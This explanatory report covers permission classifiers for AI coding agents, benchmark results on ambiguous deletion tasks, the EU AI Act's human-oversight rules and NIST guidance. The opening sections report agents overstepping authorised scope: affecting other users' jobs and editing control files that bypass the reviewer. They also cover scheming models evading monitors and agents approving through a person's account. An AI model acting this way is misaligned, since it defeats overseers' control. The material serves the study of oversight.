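In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four kinds of task: deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names.

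Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected something outside what the user had authorised:

| Unsafe actions | Blocked | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 70% |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 0 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 81% |

The file edits explain part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the project file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Claude Code allows edits inside the project without review, on the theory that developers can check and reverse them later. That makes sense for source code, but less so for a file that controls live systems.

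Even without those edits, the classifier missed 70%, mainly because the test was much harder. AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the reviewer has to identify exactly which job belongs to whom. The classifier doesn't receive the job list that the agent has read, so it often can't do this. It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it judged, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's everyday traffic, so making it stricter wouldn't solve the problem.

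The miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and the miss rate on the other three jobs was 64%. Ji and colleagues say their figure and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable, and they don't treat the gap as a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. The 17% is probably the better guide to everyday coding, and the 81% is a warning about vague requests on shared systems, such as "Clean up the old customer records."

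On the same prompts, the agent finished the job safely 29.7% of the time with no permission checks and 32.8% in auto mode. On tasks this ambiguous, a clearer request would probably help more than a reviewer.

### Have later versions done better?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of AmPermBench on a later version of auto mode. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by the same HKUST group, tested Claude Code, Codex and another coding agent with approvals switched off. When the agents acted on the instructions, which were often vague, they crossed a boundary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent and model. That supports having some kind of check, but it doesn't show how well the reviewer now works.

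Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. It now normally runs on a newer model, Sonnet 5, and its rules cover some of the situations in AmPermBench, such as a command on a shared computing cluster that affects other users' jobs. However, it still doesn't check ordinary file edits in the project folder, so the 51 misses of that kind could happen again.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of auto mode, but on different tasks and with an OpenAI model as the classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent model ran without approvals in a simpler harness. On tasks where a project's own tool did hidden damage, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. These results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic ships.

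Their explanation is that a command's text doesn't always show what it will do. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but each project defines the command for itself, so a badly written version could delete the source code.

The proposed alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. A model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% on the ordinary tasks and 7.8% on the hidden-damage tasks. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones. When the reviewing model saw the same conversation without the report, it blocked 62% of them.

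Running a command in the sandbox and then undoing its effects took a second or two, on top of about three seconds for the model's decision. But Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the sandbox, so it couldn't try out a real card charge. The billing company's rehearsal on a copy of its records uses a similar idea, and it would help an automated reviewer as much as it helps the engineer.

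### Objections and replies

An agent and its reviewer may have the same blind spots, especially when they run on the same model, as they sometimes do in Claude Code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that separate roles still help, because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge one request. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which should make it harder for an error to spread from one to the other.

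Neither reply helps when the request itself is based on a mistake. If the billing engineer asks for the migration and the plan gets the rules for annual customers wrong, the reviewer will see a command that the engineer authorised and have no particular reason to question the renewal dates. The company would still need somebody to read the plan and somebody to check a few invoices.

No reviewer of this kind offers a guarantee. OpenAI acknowledges that its own, Auto-review, can be misled, and warns that it isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write requests that look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it.

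The developers use several layers of checks. In a post on automated code review, OpenAI describes such review as one of them, alongside monitoring of a model's actions and reasoning. Written rules that ban an action add a layer that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If a user tells Claude Code not to deploy anything before a review, the classifier will enforce that, but the instruction may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session, so a company that needs the ban to hold should write it as a rule.

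People may also get worse at reviewing if they rarely do it, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. A person who sees three requests instead of 720 gets less practice, but approving hundreds of routine commands with little thought probably doesn't teach anyone much. The company could use ten minutes of the six hours it saves to reread 20 randomly chosen approvals, which would keep people familiar with the agents' work. If the automated reviewer were wrong in one approval out of ten, the sample would have an 88% chance of including a mistake, but it would usually miss mistakes that were much rarer.

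An automated reviewer can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. If it approves a harmful deletion, the developer who started the agent may never have seen the request, and the administrator who set the policy didn't know about it. Claude Code divides responsibility further by letting developers add exceptions that override some of the organisation's restrictions.

A company can reduce this problem by naming one person who owns the policy, recording every exception and keeping the most important bans in settings that developers can't change. Anthropic provides such settings for administrators. These measures make it easier to find out afterwards who allowed what, but they don't determine whether the law accepts an automated reviewer in place of a person.

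### What the developers still leave to people

By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from deploying software or running migrations on live systems, and from merging a pull request that no person has approved. A user can override most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. A general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

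This can move a person's decision earlier than the company intended. If the billing engineer writes "migrate all 40,000 customer records" at six in the evening, the classifier may treat that as approval, hours before the rehearsal report exists. To keep its gate, the company should add a rule that requires a person's approval for the migration command. Claude Code applies such a rule before the classifier sees the request, so the earlier instruction can't replace the approval.

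Some requests always go to a person rather than the automated reviewer. In Codex, the user still decides whether an agent may operate a particular app on their computer. In Claude Code, an organisation can require a person's approval for chosen tools that connect to outside services. In its auto mode, the user can't authorise sending code or secrets to an untrusted destination through the conversation, and has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

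Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The billing migration is such a change, so the engineer should still approve it, while the automated reviewer handles the hundreds of smaller requests that come before it.

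## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These duties don't apply to any system yet and will first take effect on 2 December 2027. People must then be able to oversee a high-risk system while it runs and stop it safely. Unlike guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, these rules are binding, but they don't specify where to put an approval gate or how quickly a system must stop. An automated reviewer can probably help with oversight but not replace the person, because Article 14, the main provision, requires oversight by "natural persons" (human beings).

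### Which pipelines are high-risk?

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply these tests.

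The billing pipeline is probably outside both categories. Annex III doesn't cover writing billing software or charging subscribers by the day, so Article 14 wouldn't require a gate before the migration, even if a bad migration would do a lot of damage. That could change if the agents took on other work. Annex III does cover assessing whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, and allocating work based on people's individual behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a law firm's tool that assigns cases using associates' turnaround times and responsiveness. A company that measures how many errors its reviewers catch should therefore be careful about letting an agent use those figures to assign their work.

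Suppose the billing company uses its agents to hire a night engineer. They place the advert, organise the CVs, rank the candidates, email the results and arrange the interviews. Ranking job candidates is high-risk under the draft guidelines, even when recruiters can review and override the ranking.

According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so a company can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve the results. This rule is hard on a company whose recruiters do check everything, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that approval is often a weak safeguard, and regulators would struggle to tell careful approval from a formality.

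A listed system can be exempt if the provider shows, for example, that it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. The Commission would exempt a tool that schedules interviews or confirms that a lawyer belongs to the bar. A system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, is never exempt. Human involvement can help to show that a task is preparatory, but isn't enough alone.

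A company can't avoid the rules by splitting the ranking into small steps. If several agents together influence a decision about a candidate, the draft treats them as one system. A component that would be exempt alone keeps its exemption only if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision. For example, the Commission exempts a tool that only organises CVs in a searchable database, but if that tool passes its output to a ranking agent, the two probably count as one high-risk system.

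General-purpose agents can also be high-risk. If a provider presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Terms of service that forbid hiring decisions don't exclude that use if the provider's adverts show the agent sorting CVs.

All this could still change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The amended Act calls for guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and on deployers' duties, but the Commission doesn't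 seem to have published any official guidance on Article 14 yet.

### Provider, deployer or both?

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A company that buys a recruitment tool and uses it as intended is a deployer and has fewer duties.

The billing company could easily end up as both provider and deployer. If it takes a general-purpose agent that wasn't classed as high-risk and sets it up to rank job candidates, it has changed the agent's intended purpose, and Article 25 makes the company the provider of the resulting system. It then has to supply the oversight tools as well as use them.

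The billing company may not get much help from the original provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system wasn't to be turned into a high-risk one. The billing company should check this before it builds anything. Otherwise, it could become responsible for the safe shutdown of a system whose workings the original provider doesn't have to explain.

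### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. For example, a recruiter would struggle to oversee a hiring system through a log that only a programmer can read.

Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Preventing lost money or output isn't part of that aim. The earlier gate formula counted hours of an engineer's time. That is a sensible way to protect a company's own interests, but it leaves out the loss to a qualified applicant whom the agents wrongly rejected, which the company also has to consider for a high-risk system.

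The third paragraph requires measures in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, but it must identify them before the system goes into use. It can't, for example, sell a ranking agent with only the advice to "ensure appropriate supervision".

The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

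| The overseer must be able to | In the recruitment pipeline, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the ranking handles foreign qualifications badly, and noticing when it rejects an unusual number of people |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Practising on rankings that contain deliberate mistakes |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 means "meets 80% of the requirements" or "beats 80% of applicants" |
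| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Putting a rejected candidate back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping every outgoing email while keeping all applications open |

The Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, not that they overcome it. In the experiment on silent defects, programmers missed most of the defects despite a warning. A company could give its recruiters an hour of training on automation bias and see little change in how many mistakes they catch.

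The last ability corresponds to the halt. The Act mentions a stop button "or a similar procedure", so a command or a documented sequence of steps could be enough. But the system must end in a safe state, so the stop also has to cover emails already in a queue.

The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd by searching a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

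This two-person check is the only fixed approval gate in Article 14, and the only requirement in the article that sets a number. Two people who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may well make the same mistake, however.

### Records, instructions and the people in charge

Three other articles of the Act make the oversight possible. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy that shows the wording in context.

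Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, they must also identify the people who verified each match. Article 12 has no equally specific rule for recording who approved a decision in other systems. At Manji's startup, the records didn't show whether a person or an agent had made certain approvals. A recruitment company should log who decided, what they saw and what they changed, even though Article 12 doesn't explicitly require it.

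Article 13 requires the instructions that come with the system to describe its capabilities and limitations, the human oversight measures, and any technical help for interpreting the output. Where relevant, they must also explain how the deployer can collect and read the logs.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a junior recruiter who can't halt the system without a director's signature lacks the authority, however well they know the system. A director who has never seen the interface probably lacks the competence.

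The deployer also has to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

The stop button halts one run, perhaps for ten minutes, while suspension means the company can't use the system at all for the time being. Article 26 sets no conditions for resuming use, so the company has to set its own.

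Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, so deployers will have to tell candidates that agents are ranking them.

### When do the duties start?

The high-risk duties in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through product law. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, set these dates. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities.

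The regulation postpones these four articles but doesn't reword them. Where existing product law offers equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the requirements on high-risk systems in that product area, including Article 14's oversight requirements. The regulation also moves machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

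A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date has to comply only once its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use the system, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

For agents, it isn't clear what counts as a significant change. A company might replace only the model behind its recruitment pipeline every few months and consider this routine maintenance, even though a new model could rank the same candidates quite differently. It would be risky to start using a pipeline in November 2027 and assume that it will stay exempt. The amending regulation mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

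Providers and deployers of any AI system, including the billing company, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The amended Act explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the Act's separate transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

### What does the Act leave undecided?

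The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use", but doesn't say how often somebody should check them. For a recruitment pipeline, this could mean a person watching continuously, a daily review or an alert when the share of rejections changes. A company would have to justify its choice based on the risk and the system's autonomy.

The Act also doesn't say where the gates should go. A recruiter could approve the ranking criteria, the shortlist, each rejection or only the final offer. Approving only the final offer would be hard to defend, because most candidates would have been rejected weeks earlier without the recruiter ever seeing them.

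The Act also sets no time limit for stopping a system. If a pipeline sends 380 rejection emails at one every two seconds, it finishes in under 13 minutes, so an overseer who needs 15 minutes to reach a laptop can't stop any of them. For the stop button to be useful, the company would have to hold the emails before sending them or send them more slowly.

A classifier that checks agents' actions can't be the overseer under Article 14, because it isn't a natural person. But the article doesn't require a person to look at every action, and it allows providers to build oversight measures into the system. A reasonable reading is that a classifier may filter routine actions and alert a person to the rest, provided the person can still monitor the system, override its decisions and stop it. A stricter regulator might object that people don't meaningfully oversee rejections they never see. No court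 seems to have decided whether this arrangement complies.

### What a draft standard and a Spanish guide add

Technical standards should eventually fill some of these gaps. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The relevant draft standard is prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. It came out on 7 August 2026, and DIN, the German standards body, ran a consultation on it until 7 October. DIN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives the draft's table of contents. The headings cover several questions the Act leaves open, including the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

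The draft has three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover tests for automation bias, the transition to a safe state, limits on the risk that remains when the deployer carries out the measures, and ways to disregard, override or reverse an output. The headings don't show what these sections require. For example, they don't specify how many seconds a stop may take or where approval before an ordinary action fits in.

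In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends a "human in the loop" for high-risk uses. This means that a person validates each action beforehand, even when there are many actions. With a "human on the loop", people review actions afterwards and can reverse them. AESIA discourages this for high-risk uses because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo.

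The concern about irreversible harm is sound, but following the recommendation would take a lot of time. If a recruiter spent three minutes on each of 400 applications, validating every result would take 20 hours, and the agents might save her little or no time over reading the CVs herself. If she rushed, she would probably miss many errors. The guide acknowledges that intervening in every action is often impossible at high volumes. The draft standard seems to leave room for other approaches because it makes retrospective review a separate category, though its conditions may turn out to be strict.

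Whichever approach a company chooses, AESIA says the system needs a way to be shut down immediately and a continuity plan for restoring its work. The Act refers to a halt "in a safe state", which can conflict with immediate shutdown. For example, stopping the recruitment agents halfway through a batch might leave some candidates rejected and equally qualified ones still waiting.

Two more of the agency's suggestions are worth copying. The first is to record both the system's proposal and the person's final decision. A company could then see, for example, that a recruiter had changed only one ranking in 600, and ask why.

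The second is a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot it and give the right one. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since in live use someone could act on the planted error. Testing this way is safer than planting cases among genuine applications, but less realistic.

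### Can anyone test whether the oversight works?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as "there is a stop button" and "the overseer has received training". Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how many bad outputs they catch.

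A checklist takes little effort, but a company can complete one and still have overseers who miss most errors. Testing overseers directly gives better evidence, but it needs experts and time, and the results may not carry over to other workplaces. A company would need to plant roughly 100 errors to estimate the share a recruiter catches to within about ten percentage points. It might have to repeat the test after replacing the model or the recruiter. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often such tests should happen.

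They also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. After an incident, a company could always argue that its set-up had been the best available. Small firms, meanwhile, may avoid useful systems because they can't tell whether they comply. Both worries are stronger for recruitment than for biometrics, because the provider of a recruitment system assesses its own compliance rather than using an outside body.

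Some requirements may have no agreed right answer to test against. Oversight is supposed to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including unfair treatment, but fairness has several definitions that a system can't always satisfy at once. Two auditors could watch a recruiter override a system's ranking of candidates and disagree about whether she corrected a bias or introduced one.

Some of the five abilities in Article 14 are easier to test than others. A company can test its stop with a drill, and it can ask recruiters what a score means and mark the answers. Vigilance is much harder to measure. A sensible audit could combine the stop drill with a checklist for the written instructions and planted errors for the reviewers of the riskiest decisions.

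### The recruitment pipeline, phase by phase

This example is set in 2028. The billing company has built its recruitment pipeline from a general-purpose agent, so it is both provider and deployer. It expects 400 applicants for the night engineer's job and plans to interview 20. It has named a recruiter as overseer, who can halt the pipeline without asking anyone. The classifications below follow the Commission's draft examples, and the controls are one way to meet the Act's duties.

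| Phase | Status if the phase stood alone | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise the job | High-risk if the agent targets the advert at particular users | Recruiter approves the audience |
| Organise the CVs | Exempt | Spot checks against the original CVs |
| Check qualifications | Exempt if the agent only confirms a credential, high-risk if it produces a risk score | A person follows up anything unconfirmed |
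| Rank the candidates | High-risk | Recruiter reviews the shortlist and a sample of rejections |
| Send the results | No draft example, but the emails carry out the ranking | Emails wait for approval |
| Schedule interviews | Exempt | Escalation of clashes and special requests |
| Score interview answers | High-risk | Interviewers judge first, then see the score |

**Advertising.** An agent that decides who sees the advert can exclude people before they apply, and later gates only cover those who did. The recruiter should therefore approve the audience before the advert runs. She can stop a badly targeted campaign at any time, but a safe state also means extending the deadline so that the people it missed can still apply. The application form is a good place to tell candidates that AI will help assess them.

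The agent that organises the CVs feeds the ranking agent, so it is probably part of the high-risk system. Its errors are easy to miss because the recruiter may see only the summary. If it drops a job that a candidate held abroad, the ranking will still look reasonable. Comparing 20 summaries with the original CVs should reveal a common fault, and the log should link each summary to its original CV.

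**Checking qualifications.** An agent that searches an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" does a narrow task. "Not confirmed" could mean that a candidate lied or that she changed her name when she married, so the agent should pass such cases to a person instead of to the ranking agent. If the company also built a risk score from candidates' online activity, it would be profiling them, and no exemption would be available.

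**Ranking.** The recruiter needs to see the criteria, the reasons for each score and the known weaknesses of the ranking. She should also read a random sample of the 380 candidates outside the top 20, because checking only the top 20 would never reveal a good candidate ranked 200th. If the agent wrongly rejected 19 of the 380, a sample of 40 would have an 89% chance of including at least one of those 19. If she recognised each mistake half the time, her chance of catching at least one would be about 65%. At three minutes each, the sample takes two hours.

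She can't detect every kind of unfairness by reading CVs one at a time. Suppose half the applicants are women, as qualified on average as the men, and the shortlist has 14 men and six women. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. But if the shortlists for five similar vacancies had 70 men and 30 women in total, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in 10,000. A company that hires an engineer twice a year would need two and a half years of records to detect this pattern, so it should keep suitable summaries for longer than the six-month minimum for logs. Data-protection law limits how long it can keep the applications themselves. The amended Act also lets deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary and the required safeguards are in place.

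If the recruiter finds a pattern like that, the company has reason to think the system threatens candidates' right to equal treatment. The company should then suspend the ranking agent and inform the authority, rather than just override a few results. Staff can read the applications themselves in the meantime.

Rejection emails should wait until the recruiter has finished her checks. An overnight delay does candidates little harm, but a good candidate who is wrongly rejected may accept another job. Her approval should cover only the exact list she reviewed. If she presses stop while the emails are going out, the harness should cancel the unsent ones, keep every application open and show her which candidates have already been emailed.

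Most interview scheduling can run without approval. In the Commission's example, candidates can ask for a sign-language interpreter or extra time. The scheduling agent needs that information, but the agent that scores candidates doesn't. If the two agents share a database, a request for help could influence the score, and it would be harder to argue that the scheduler is a separate, exempt tool. Separate credentials would keep the scoring agent from seeing these requests.

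Interviewers should write down their own judgement of each interview before they see the agent's score, so that they don't anchor on it. The company can then record both and look into large differences. Interviewers must also be free to act on their own view. If they have to justify to a manager only their disagreements with the score, most will soon learn to agree with it.

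## What does NIST guidance ask for?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to decide who oversees each AI system, put that in writing and be able to switch the system off. NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce, as Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) explains, and its *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is voluntary. The framework can apply to any AI system, including those that the EU AI Act doesn't class as high-risk, so the billing company can use it for the migration and the card charges as well as for hiring.

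### How voluntary guidance can become binding

The simplest way to make NIST guidance binding is through a contract. Suppose a bank wants to buy 500 staff subscriptions, and its standard contract requires suppliers to "follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". Once the billing company signs, ignoring the framework is a breach of contract. Government rules can have a similar effect. Federal agencies have to apply NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to their own systems, although most private companies can ignore it.

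Courts and regulators may also treat NIST's advice as a measure of reasonable care. Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks even a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a benchmark for regulators, agencies and plaintiffs. Pillsbury (2026) suggests that NIST's standards for agents could influence procurement requirements and how supervisors treat financial institutions. Both are law firms that sell legal advice, so they have a reason to stress the risk. Still, if the billing company overcharged thousands of customers, the customers' lawyers could reasonably ask why it had no written procedure for stopping its agents when NIST had recommended one years earlier.

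The bank's clause is too vague to be much use. The framework lists 72 outcomes, and NIST lets organisations choose which groups of them to apply. The billing company could adopt a handful and truthfully say it uses the framework. A better contract would name the outcomes that matter to the bank and the evidence it expects, such as the results of a shutdown drill every six months.

### What would the billing company have to show?

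NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the outcomes under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Five outcomes relate most directly to human stop controls.

In GOVERN 3.2, NIST asks for policies that define and separate people's roles in overseeing AI systems and in "human-AI configurations", the arrangements in which people and AI work together. The billing pipeline's policy could fit on one page. Under it, the automated reviewer may approve routine commands, the engineer approves the plan and the migration, and the engineer, the deputy and the senior support worker on shift can each stop charging. It should also forbid agents from submitting approvals through a person's account, which happened at Manji's startup. To show that it follows the policy, the company could produce the access settings that enforce it.

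Under MAP 3.5, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. A diagram of the gates would cover the defining and documenting. The assessment is harder, and NIST doesn't specify a method or a pass mark. The company could use the test with old migration reports and planted errors. If the engineer caught three errors out of 20, that would be just under the 17% that the migration gate needs to be worth its time. A test this small couldn't show whether the true rate is above or below 17%, but it would be much better evidence than general agreement that the process looks sensible.

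MEASURE 2.6 is the framework's closest equivalent to a performance test for a halt. Under it, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when working beyond the limits of its knowledge. Safety measurements should include real-time monitoring and response times to failures.

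The company therefore needs a stated tolerance to judge whether its halt is fast enough. Suppose it accepts at most 100 wrong charges. The new software sends 500 at a time, so the first batch would break the limit before anyone received an alert. The company would have to reduce the first batch to 100 and have the harness check those charges against the old billing records before sending more. For the part about knowledge limits, it could add a customer with an unfamiliar contract, such as a gift subscription, to the test data. The run should pause and ask somebody how to bill that customer instead of guessing.

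In MANAGE 2.4, NIST asks for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who understand their responsibilities for using them. NIST doesn't define the three verbs precisely. For the billing pipeline, superseding could mean going back to the old billing software, disengaging could mean cutting the new software off from the payment processor, and deactivating could mean ending every process and revoking every credential.

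NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the framework's companion Playbook, describes when an organisation may need to take an AI system out of service, such as when a risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance or when monitoring detects a danger that nobody can reduce in time. The Playbook also suggests setting thresholds beforehand, keeping backup systems, investigating the root cause, and deciding what would justify restarting the system. The billing company could meet most of this with its limit on night-time charges, a tested restore program and written conditions for restarting.

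It would also have to preserve evidence for investigators and lawyers, which can conflict with a fast stop. If the engineer cuts the power to the server that holds the only log, the company may never learn which charges were in progress. The harness should therefore copy each log entry to a separate machine immediately. Because NIST wants people to understand their responsibilities, the bank could reasonably phone the deputy during normal operation and ask what they would do if charging went wrong.

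MANAGE 4.1 covers the period after the system goes live. The organisation should have working plans for monitoring, user feedback, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and its retirement. On the billing night, a customer could have noticed a wrong charge at 2:01, nine minutes before the engineer's alert. To use that information, the company would need a rule that, for example, three complaints about charges within five minutes trigger a call. It would also have to show that support staff can refund a charge the software has recorded as correct, and that it repeats the tests whenever it changes the model behind its agents.

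NIST is revising the framework. *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (ABA Banking Journal, February 2026) reported that bankers, software companies and other industry groups had asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework voluntary and preserve its core structure. GOVERN 3.2 may well move, because it sits in a category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to those subjects. A contract should therefore quote the wording it relies on, so that renumbering doesn't change what the supplier promised.

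### Deactivation in the generative AI profile

In July 2024, NIST published AI 600-1, a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI. It suggests actions for many of the outcomes, and its advice on deactivation is more concrete than the framework's. AI 600-1 advises organisations to set specific criteria for deactivating a system, review them regularly, and have protocols that ensure they can deactivate it. It also advises them to have a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk.

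For the billing company, "more than 100 charges in a night, or any charge to a customer whose paid period hasn't ended" would be a better criterion than "charging behaves abnormally", which is vague enough that people could argue at two in the morning about whether it had been met.

When a system meets the criteria, the profile suggests escalating the incident to the organisation's risk management authority. Staff could badly delay a halt if they took this to mean that they needed permission first. In a small company, that authority may be a finance director who is asleep when the incident happens. The company should let the engineer stop charging at once and then inform the director, who can decide how long to keep the system off.

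The profile also recommends a communication plan for deactivation that covers the reasons, workarounds, removal of users' access, alternative processes and contact information. Engineers may neglect this plan because the stop works without it. But if nobody tells the support team that charging is off, they may promise customers refunds that the payment system can't send.

Some of the advice is dated, because NIST wrote the profile before long-running agents were common, and much of the profile concerns generated text and images. For example, NIST suggests recording when people override the system, which is useful for judging a gate, but it asks only whether the overrides relate to the origin of the content. A company that uses agents should also record what the person saw, how long they took and whether the override was right.

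### What has NIST published in 2026?

NIST has published a good deal about agents this year, but little of it tells an operator what to do. Its final report on monitoring, AI 800-4, came out in March. In it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draw on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories:

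| Category | A question for the billing company |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Do the charges match what customers owe? |
| Operational | Are the servers and the payment connection working? |
| Human factors | Can the engineer understand what the agents are doing? |
| Security | Has somebody hijacked an agent? |
| Compliance | Do the charges follow consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | What does automated billing do to people in general? |

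On the billing night, only the functionality check and perhaps the compliance check would have found a problem, because the servers were running perfectly and nobody had attacked them. A company that relies mostly on its server software for monitoring could easily see no warnings while it charges the wrong people.

NIST (2026) mainly lists gaps and open questions, and it sets no requirements. The open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automated monitoring with checks by people, which are two of the decisions the billing company most needs help with. Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, so the company isn't unusual in having to work out its own schedule.

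In February, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its aims as helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work, so operators have nothing to comply with yet. NIST also asked for comments by 9 March on how to secure agents, and by 2 April on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation.

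The concept paper is relevant to stop controls because separate identities let an operator cut off one agent at a time. However, it is an early document that describes a problem and a possible project, so a company that treated it as a specification might have to redo the work later.

NIST has also been planning security control overlays for agents, which select and adapt controls from a general catalogue such as SP 800-53 for one kind of system. For the billing agents, an overlay might turn a general control on managing accounts into an instruction to give each agent short-lived credentials. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that commenters, including Amazon and Microsoft, most often asked NIST to add to its existing frameworks in this way instead of creating a separate regime for agents. Both companies would have to follow any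 new regime, so they have an interest in a familiar one, but a small company that already uses the catalogue would probably also find an overlay easier. Before relying on an overlay or the identity paper, a company should check whether NIST has issued a final version.

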